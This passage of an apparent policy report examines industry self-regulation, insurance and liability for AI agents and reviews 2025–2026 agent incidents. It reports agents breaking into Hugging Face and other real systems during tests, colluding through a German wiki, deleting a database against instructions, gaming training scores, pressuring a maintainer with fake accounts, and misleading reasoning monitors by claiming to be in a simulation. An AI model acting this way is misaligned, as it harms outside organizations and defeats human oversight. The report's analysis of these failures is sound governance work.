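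For this reason, someone outside the industry must also see the findings and be able to act on them. King and Lenox suggest that penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. The NRC played this role for INPO, and the SEC plays it for FINRA. King's Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, likewise finds that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they need a forum for changing their rules as conditions change.

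An industry also polices itself better when its members suffer from one another's accidents and have few secrets to protect. These conditions made nuclear utilities unusually good at policing themselves, and may explain why new reactor companies are more reluctant to do so. The utilities learned that they shared a reputation from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The accident caused no immediate deaths, so an industry doesn't always need a disaster that kills many people to learn this.

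These conditions come from a handful of cases, and INPO met most of them at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Responsible Care's accident record suggests that a program can do some good without most of them when safety already serves the company's interests. The case for legal compulsion is much stronger when the harm falls on outsiders. A government can make membership compulsory, give inspectors access and back their findings with penalties, as in proposals for supervised self-regulation of AI. Making fierce competitors share what they know about their own failures would be much harder.

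## What do standards bodies, insurers and courts add?

Insurers, standards bodies and courts can all put pressure on a company without a new statute. The insurer that helped keep nuclear utilities in INPO used a method that American boiler insurers had learned more than a century earlier, when they made inspection a condition of cover. The history of boilers shows how much this pressure achieved by itself and where it needed a law.

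### From an insurer's inspection to a state law

Munich Re's *The history of HSB* dates the founding of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (now HSB) to June 30, 1866, fourteen months after the steamboat Sultana exploded. According to HSB, most people then dismissed boiler explosions as acts of God. Its founders sold inspection and insurance together. The policy gave owners a reason to let the inspector in, and it gave the company a reason to inspect properly, because the company paid for damage from faults its inspector missed. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had no such reason, because they collected their fee from the owner and lost nothing if the boiler burst.

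The founders had very little data. The actuarial paper *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* says they set their first premiums partly from the meager records of English boiler companies, but probably more from their own judgment. In January 1871 their inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), a reprint from Scientific American. That is about one dangerous defect for every six boilers.

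Insurance affected only the owners who bought it, and more than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It killed 58 people and injured 117, according to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) recounts that a manager at the Hartford company blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". Engineers traced the explosion to a crack hidden where two plates overlapped at a riveted seam. A better inspection might not have found the crack, but a design rule could require a different kind of seam.

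A five-person Board of Boiler Rules wrote a short document for Massachusetts. It limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and covered details such as plugs and rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Manufacturers complained of "needless government interference", but the state passed its boiler law in 1907, about two years after the explosion.

Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own codes. A boiler had to meet the code of the state where it was used, which made manufacturing difficult and expensive, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. In 1911 Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a common code. According to ASME, a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it. ASME published the code in 1915, and it became binding wherever a state adopted it. Western manufacturers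 feared that eastern firms would take over the market if California adopted the code. But according to the state, California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply.

Private inspection began 39 years before the Grover explosion, but the binding rule came after it. Industry then helped spread the rule because one national code was cheaper than a dozen different ones. AI companies facing different state laws have a similar motive, although a weak federal law could also satisfy it.

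In 1894 the engineer William Merrill set up what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago, with money from fire insurers who were worried about the new electrical wiring. The laboratory tested electrical products but sold no insurance. It listed the products that passed, so an insurer could check the list instead of testing every lamp in a building. Manufacturers paid for the tests, which gave the laboratory a reason to be lenient, but its approval was worth little unless insurers trusted it. No single famous disaster prompted the laboratory, though electrical fires were already common.

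Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its model codes have legal force only once a state or local government adopts them, and most do, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers encourage adoption by grading how strictly each community enforces its code and basing premiums on the grade.

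### Standards for AI agents

At their first meeting in 1880, ASME's members discussed standard screw threads, which let one firm's bolt fit another firm's nut. Their boiler safety code came 35 years later. Some standards for AI agents also help products work together, while others are meant to make the agents safe.

| Standard or project | What it covers | Main purpose | Why anyone would follow it |
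|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation's protocols | How agents connect to tools and data | Working together | Products that ignore them connect to less |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Shared protocols, security and identity | Both | Voluntary, but government buyers may ask for it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI | Safety, indirectly | Customers may want a certificate |
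| European standards for the AI Act | Technical detail for the Act's high-risk rules | Safety | Following them creates a presumption of compliance |
| OWASP's list for agents | Ten major security risks | Safety | Voluntary, a reference for developers and testers |
| AIUC-1 | Safety and reliability of agents | Safety | One insurer requires it for cover |

Standards that let products work together spread easily because each company gains by adopting them. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, which many of its competitors already used to connect agents to tools and data. A safety standard that slows a company down doesn't spread as easily, because a rival can gain by ignoring it.

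Easier connections can also make an agent more dangerous. If an attacker hijacks an agent through an email, the damage depends on how many accounts and tools the agent can reach. But a shared protocol provides a common place to add checks. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* states that agents should both work together smoothly and act securely for their users. The initiative includes research on agent identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). A reliable way to identify agents would let a hotel check whose agent is booking a room and help a court determine whose agent caused a loss.

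NIST collected comments on AI agent security and identity in early 2026. The law firm Pillsbury told financial institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards affected procurement requirements and supervisors' expectations. A voluntary standard could become binding this way without a vote in Congress.

Most of the documents aimed at safety are less specific than the Massachusetts boiler rules. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, requires an organization to assess its risks, assign responsibilities and keep improving. It has the same weakness as Responsible Care's codes, because a company could do all this and still sell an agent that books the wrong hotel.

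In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published its list of risks for AI agents, such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory, and suggested ways to reduce them. But the list sets no pass mark that an inspector could check, as a boiler inspector in Massachusetts could by reading a gauge to see whether the pressure was above 25 pounds. A comparable rule for agents might set the largest payment an agent can make without approval, or the share of planted instructions it must resist in a test.

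The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards to support the AI Act, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Partly for that reason, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, CSIS reports. Companies can't easily comply with a general duty until someone has worked out what it means in practice, but relying on standards bodies to do this also lets a slow committee delay a law.

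### How liability should make a company careful

The firm in the earlier example could spend $10 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 0.5%, but declined because it would bear only 40% of the damage. If courts made it pay for all the damage, spending the $10 million would save it $12.5 million a year on average, so it would go ahead.

If the firm buys insurance, an insurer that understands the risk would charge $15 million a year without the measure and $2.5 million with it, plus its own costs and profit. The firm still saves $12.5 million by being careful, but the saving is now a discount on this year's premium, which is harder to ignore than a lawsuit that may never come. The insurer can also inspect the firm or refuse to cover it.

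This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same price either way, and the firm saves nothing by spending the $10 million. The firm would then be less careful than if it had no insurance and feared the lawsuit, a problem economists call moral hazard. The firm must also face the threat of a lawsuit in the first place. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company has little reason to insure against costs it will never have to pay.

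Liability also stops working when the damage exceeds what the firm owns, because a bankrupt firm can't lose any more. In this example, the measure pays for itself only if the firm has at least $400 million to lose. A firm with $150 million would save less than $4 million a year. An essay in the magazine Noema gives the extreme case of an AI system that kills a million people. Any realistic award would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater.

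Insurance can fill this gap only if insurers will sell enough of it. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an insurance industry report with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, suggests a layered scheme like the one for American nuclear plants. CSIS describes the proposed scheme as roughly $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool of tens of billions of dollars, with the government backing both.

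Victims also have to prove who harmed them. If they could do so for only one accident in four, the safety measure would save the firm about $3.1 million a year, and the firm would again decline it. Proving who is responsible is hard with agents because several parties can blame one another. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms also limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months of fees. Someone who never signed those terms can still sue, but has to show that OpenAI did something wrong.

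American courts have limited experience with liability claims involving AI. According to Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), they have usually treated software as a service, which keeps it outside the stricter rules for defective products. Makers of partly automated cars mostly escaped liability for crashes until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a death.

Courts can act on small harms. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay it, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the company responsible for what its chatbot had said and awarded him 812 Canadian dollars. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop before it hurts anyone, but they mostly wait for an injured person to sue.

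### What cyber insurance did for security

A shortage of past claims is another obstacle, and cyber insurers have faced it for more than two decades. In 2002, California passed the first American law on reporting data breaches. Customers who learned that companies had lost their data sued, and the companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. By 2012, officials hoped that insurers would use their claims records to find out which precautions worked and reward companies that adopted them.

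In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff write that cyber insurers mostly did not reward companies for better security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security saw little or no discount. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

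Insurers also had cheaper ways to cut their losses than improving security. They sent in lawyers after a break-in, and some of those lawyers kept findings off the record so that nobody could use them in a lawsuit. This reduced the payout and made it harder for anyone to learn what had gone wrong.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI agents. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, another of their 2025 essays, gives examples of agents that place unwanted orders or send money to the wrong place. Companies can usually keep such errors quiet, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work best. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments require incident reports, audits and tests early on.

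Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI agents, is more hopeful. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he says cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on a few requirements, including multi-factor authentication. He adds that even crude premiums discourage excessive risk-taking, because companies pay more when they do more of a risky activity. He also doubts that a lack of data makes insurance unworkable. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. Insurers can also test an AI agent by attacking it, cheaply and before any loss, which nobody can do with a working reactor.

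Both sides argue mainly from how insurers behave rather than by comparing break-ins at insured and uninsured companies, so it is unclear how much insurance improved security. Schwarcz and Wolff have the better case on cyber insurance's first two decades, since Trout himself says that insurers overcame their information problem only recently. If agent insurance took as long, it would arrive long after agents had become common.

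### Whether insurers now cover agents

Most insurance that covers losses from agents does so by accident, under policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The industry calls this "silent" cover. According to the research behind *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, and insurers mostly haven't priced it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies. The company behind the figure, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), does sell them. Even if the figure is too high, silent cover does little for safety, because an insurer that hasn't thought about agents won't ask how a customer controls them.

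Insurers are starting to exclude AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim that involves the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an unproven accusation. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August.

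Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Policies are usually written for attacks by an intruder. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes private data, the policy may not pay because nobody broke in. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not be covered, because most policies require a human attacker or malicious code, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*.

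Some insurers now cover AI explicitly. In December 2026 the cyber insurer Coalition added cover for technology companies whose AI makes an error that harms a client, according to Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026). Two newer companies work more like the boiler insurers. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer, but only for agents that meet its AIUC-1 standard, with outside tests every quarter. Harbor, a start-up, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

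An insurer that tests agents has a stronger reason to be strict than a certifier whose only income is a fee from the developer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses this argument to oppose plans that would let developers choose and pay their certifiers, and favours compulsory insurance instead. But how strict an insurer is depends on its losses, and there have been few so far. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that in October the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh spoke of "very limited claim activity to date".

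### Can insurers and courts manage without new laws?

The insurance law scholars Sharkey and Abraham predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover many AI losses, and both scholars expect explicit AI cover to start small and grow, as cyber insurance did. A defender of relying on insurers and courts can add that the duty of ordinary care already applies to AI agents. Courts would gradually decide what that duty requires, insurers would turn those decisions into conditions of cover, and both could change course more easily than Congress.

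The boiler record partly supports this. Insurers wrote specifications and found dangerous defects decades before Massachusetts had a boiler law, though they started with hardly any data. But their inspectors could look inside a boiler, and one boiler's explosion didn't cause others to explode. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of insured companies at once, which is why insurers fear it. Even for boilers, which were easier to insure, the rules didn't apply to uninsured owners until states made them compulsory.

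Cyber insurance became a nearly $15 billion-a-year global business, so Sharkey and Abraham may well be right that insurance for AI agents will grow. But the cyber market grew quickly only after California required companies to disclose breaches, and its growth is weak evidence that computers became safer. Trout's best example also began with legislation. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery probably contributed too.

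Insurers and courts therefore seem most useful once a law has made harm visible or settled who pays for it. Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout and CSIS disagree about how much insurance can do, but all want better data on AI incidents. CSIS proposes a database modeled on the American aviation system, to which pilots and controllers submit tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. That system removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties. With similar reports about AI agents, an insurer could raise its estimate of a risk, and its premiums, before anyone suffered a loss.

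## What harm have AI agents done, and what did companies change afterwards?

AI has no near-miss reporting system as thorough as aviation's. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents only from AI companies, victims, outside researchers and government testers. A company that never searches its own records therefore looks safer than one that searches them and publishes what it finds.

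In an early case from July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product and had told the agent to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin described the episode publicly within days, and he later restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company was separating test databases from live ones so that agents would not touch real data while building a program. Replit had good reason to respond quickly, because Lemkin was a paying customer with a large audience.

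### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the most serious incident so far, in July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, to look for ways to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. Many of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly thought the scoring system would reject it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into an account at another service and systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

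Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff made the connection the next day, and the company disclosed its role on July 21. By then, OpenAI had missed at least three chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and going online without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but Axios reports that the staff on call let the test continue.
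- On July 4, heavy traffic from agents knocked out an internal system. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

The agents were online again within days. OpenAI responded to the third near miss, but it treated the problem as an outage and did not address the agents' conduct.

OpenAI changed much more after the harm. By July 28 it had shut down the research model mainly responsible and restricted access to it, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

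OpenAI now requires software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It has improved its monitors since studying the incident, so that result may overstate how well they work. OpenAI already used such monitoring on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but had not applied it to these tests.

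OpenAI made one change specifically for the victim, giving Hugging Face access to its models without safety filters, The Record reports. Such filters on commercial AI models had blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyze the attack, so its team had used a model it could run itself.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all such tests that day and had found three intrusions by the next day. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. In each intrusion, a Claude model attacked a real organization during an exercise that Anthropic had told it was a simulation. A mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet.

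One model took credentials from a company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. The third broke into a company's online application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. On July 27, Anthropic told the two victims it could reach, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, these intrusions might never have been discovered.

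The three cases involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate may understate the problem, because the search missed a fourth intrusion, which happened in January and which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

Anthropic's September assessment was also harsher than its July one. Anthropic now reported that the first model had deleted records. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, largely because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Companies' early accounts of their own incidents are useful, but the July account was too favorable to Anthropic's models.

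Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. New software now blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asked outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the tests offline by default, state what the model may attack, monitor every run in real time and confirm that the task has a solution.

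Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had made large changes before it knew of any intrusion. In February it discarded three days of training because a model was learning to game its scoring. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps show that a frontier developer can act on early signs of trouble. But Anthropic had less reason to wait because the steps also improved its product, since a model that cheats on its training tasks is less useful to customers. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked tests, especially those run by contractors.

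### Other developers and testers

The same contractor, Irregular, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic notified it on July 27. On July 29, OpenAI models in another of Irregular's tests got online because of a misconfiguration and exploited a real website, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the fictional company name it chose for one test turned out to match a real web domain. A contractor's mistake can affect every developer that uses it, and a rule that one developer makes for itself doesn't protect the others.

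Agents also went beyond what they were allowed to do during government testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 such cases between July 25 and 28, spread over 10 of its 122 test runs. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm and that it has since improved its security and monitoring.

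Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Robinson (2026) counts the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers with disclosed incidents. He warns against treating them all as the same kind of escape, because some involved failed containment and others a faulty setup or unclear permission. If he is right, keeping tests offline would prevent some incidents but not all.

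### Agents that weren't supposed to be hacking

OpenAI said on July 28 that it had found no evidence of similar behavior by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes. Later discoveries made the Hugging Face break-in look less isolated. On September 4, Reuters reported that agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German website and used it to exchange information. The agents began posting on this little-used wiki on May 24 and made about 13,000 edits in one week in June, according to a timeline by the software developer Willison. The known damage was mostly the mess left on the wiki, which a volunteer began cleaning up on June 2. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks.

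In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) then linked OpenAI's agents to attempts to hack an American public data site in May and an Australian government health site in June. The agents were trying to look up ordinary statistics, so this behavior isn't confined to hacking tests. The researchers found no sign that either attempt had worked, though their data were incomplete. On the day they published, September 23, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

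A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reported two more failed attempts, on the websites of the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. It found no case of agents obtaining private information. The same team's first report had also traced suspicious activity as late as September 16, three weeks after OpenAI described its new controls. The evidence doesn't show whose agents these were, but if they were OpenAI's, the controls had not stopped everything.

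Anthropic's agents also used government websites without permission. In May and August, a model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. In July, another Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

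Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded in October by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The visa forms were submitted in August, after the company had already stopped and reviewed its cybersecurity tests. That first response focused on the kind of test that had gone wrong, so agents doing office tasks could still reach real websites.

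### An impossible task at Trajectory Labs

In October 2026, AI agents being tested by Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that didn't exist and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI counts three such events in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and reports that the agents reached no private data. Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory tried redirecting them to a copy of the site, but they went back to the real one twice.

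In August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published warnings about impossible tasks. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any of its models. An impossible task may still be a sensible way to test whether an agent will misbehave, as Trajectory was doing, but the agent shouldn't be able to reach other people's websites during the test.

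Both organizations published reports in November. Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterward. Neely argues that this kind of openness has done more to set standards for evaluators than any bill now before a legislature. He concedes that two reports are thin evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect. Epoch AI also knew that it had been a target, while many of the other victims didn't know that they had been.

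### How long the public waited

| Incident | When agents acted | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | July 2025 | July 2025 | The customer | Days |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January 2026 | September 9 | Anthropic | Over 7 months |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April | July 30 | Anthropic | About 4 months |
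| Visa applications | May and August | October | Anthropic | About 5 months |
| German wiki | From May 24 | September 4 | Researchers, through Reuters | About 15 weeks |
| Australian health site | June 20–21 | September 23 | Researchers and the prime minister | About 3 months |
| False police tip | July | October | Anthropic | Over 2 months |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 | Hugging Face | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
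| AISI's tests | July 25–28 | August 4 | AISI | 10 days |
| Epoch AI's website | October | November | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs | Weeks |

Disclosure took days or weeks when a victim or tester noticed the problem quickly. In the other cases it took months, mostly because nobody was looking for problems. Anthropic stopped its tests within a day of finding the first signs of trouble, but the earliest intrusion had happened about six months before.

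### Do the changes pass the four tests?

| Change | Covers those who matter? | Changed behavior? | Independent check? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring rules and training pause | One developer | Yes, it delayed training | Of the incident, not the changes | None from outside |
| Anthropic's rules for tests and outside testers | One developer and some of its testers | Yes, but at first mainly in riskier tests and training | A review of the incidents, agreed in September | None stated |
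| Epoch AI's proposed standards | They bind nobody | Too early to tell | No | Bad publicity |

The companies do best on the second test. OpenAI reports that its pause caused significant costs and delays, so it was more than a public relations exercise. Anthropic tested its newer models on a simulation of the malicious software incident, and they did serious harm in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with 80% for the model involved in the real incident. The improvement is large, but 30% is still high, and a simulation may not predict how a model behaves on real systems.

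Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it, which matters for both companies. Anthropic found that its new live blocking software reliably caught the behavior from its incidents. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the malicious software case, because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. OpenAI's main remedy also depends on reading what models write as they reason.

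Independent checking has been limited. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and its planned fixes were outside their remit, so they could check much of its account of what went wrong but not whether the fixes work. METR has a broader agreement with Anthropic, which lasts at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information.

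Even a longer review would face a problem that Cotra raises separately in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies don't state their safety claims in a standard form that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI switched its monitoring on, but would find it much harder to check whether that makes the next model safe.

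No outside body penalizes companies for abandoning these changes. If OpenAI ignored its 30-minute rule, the public might never find out. On September 16, the company published six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers misbehavior by its models and is also voluntary. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

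### Disasters or near misses?

None of these incidents was a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's four intrusions caused limited harm. Outsiders lost control of private data or systems and had to repair the damage. The visa forms, the attempts on Epoch AI's site and AISI's incident were near misses at most. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, takes a similar middle position in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), placing three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control.

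Frontier developers therefore didn't need a disaster to change how they work. But OpenAI made its largest changes only after its agents had harmed another company, even though its staff had seen the warning signs seven weeks earlier. Anthropic acted earlier on problems in training, but it acted on the tests where its models were doing harm only after OpenAI's disclosure.

The Hugging Face attack could also have been worse. The agents gained administrator-level access to several of the company's server clusters. Some refused to join the attack because it was outside their task, but hundreds of others continued. The damage stayed limited largely because the agents were looking for answers to a test. Fortune (2026) raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital, where agents with equally narrow aims could do far more damage.

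## What joint rules have AI companies agreed, and who enforces them?

The precautions that OpenAI and Anthropic took after the summer's incidents apply mainly to their own work, so a rival can skip them and release its agents sooner. A joint rule would remove that advantage if every important developer followed it. AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, three years before the break-in at Hugging Face, but none came with a penalty for breaking it.

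### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Among other things, they agreed to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, label AI-generated content and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in 2024.

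The commitments were not binding and covered only future models more powerful than those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out. The Center, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, strongly supported them anyway. In its statement, *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, it argued that companies could accept more oversight and still compete, and said it hoped binding measures would follow.

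The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments nominally remain in effect, but later pledges have mostly replaced them. Inflection, one of the original seven, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that each agreed to publish how it would measure the risks of its most capable models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. The signatories included xAI and China's Zhipu AI, and four more companies joined later.

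Companies call the resulting documents frontier safety frameworks. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It describes the tests that would reveal it and the safeguards the company must have before it continues. The Asilomar scientists also matched precautions to the estimated danger. Under these frameworks, however, each company sets its own danger levels, runs the tests and decides whether its model has reached one of those levels. Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025. Laws in California and the European Union have since made parts of the promise compulsory for the largest developers.

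Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded a permanent organization, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, a few days after the first White House commitments. It is a nonprofit for discussing and promoting AI safety, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This may help a careful company learn from another's problems. But the Forum doesn't inspect its members the way INPO inspects nuclear plants, and three of its four founders are now planning a separate body to set standards.

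### Did the companies keep their word?

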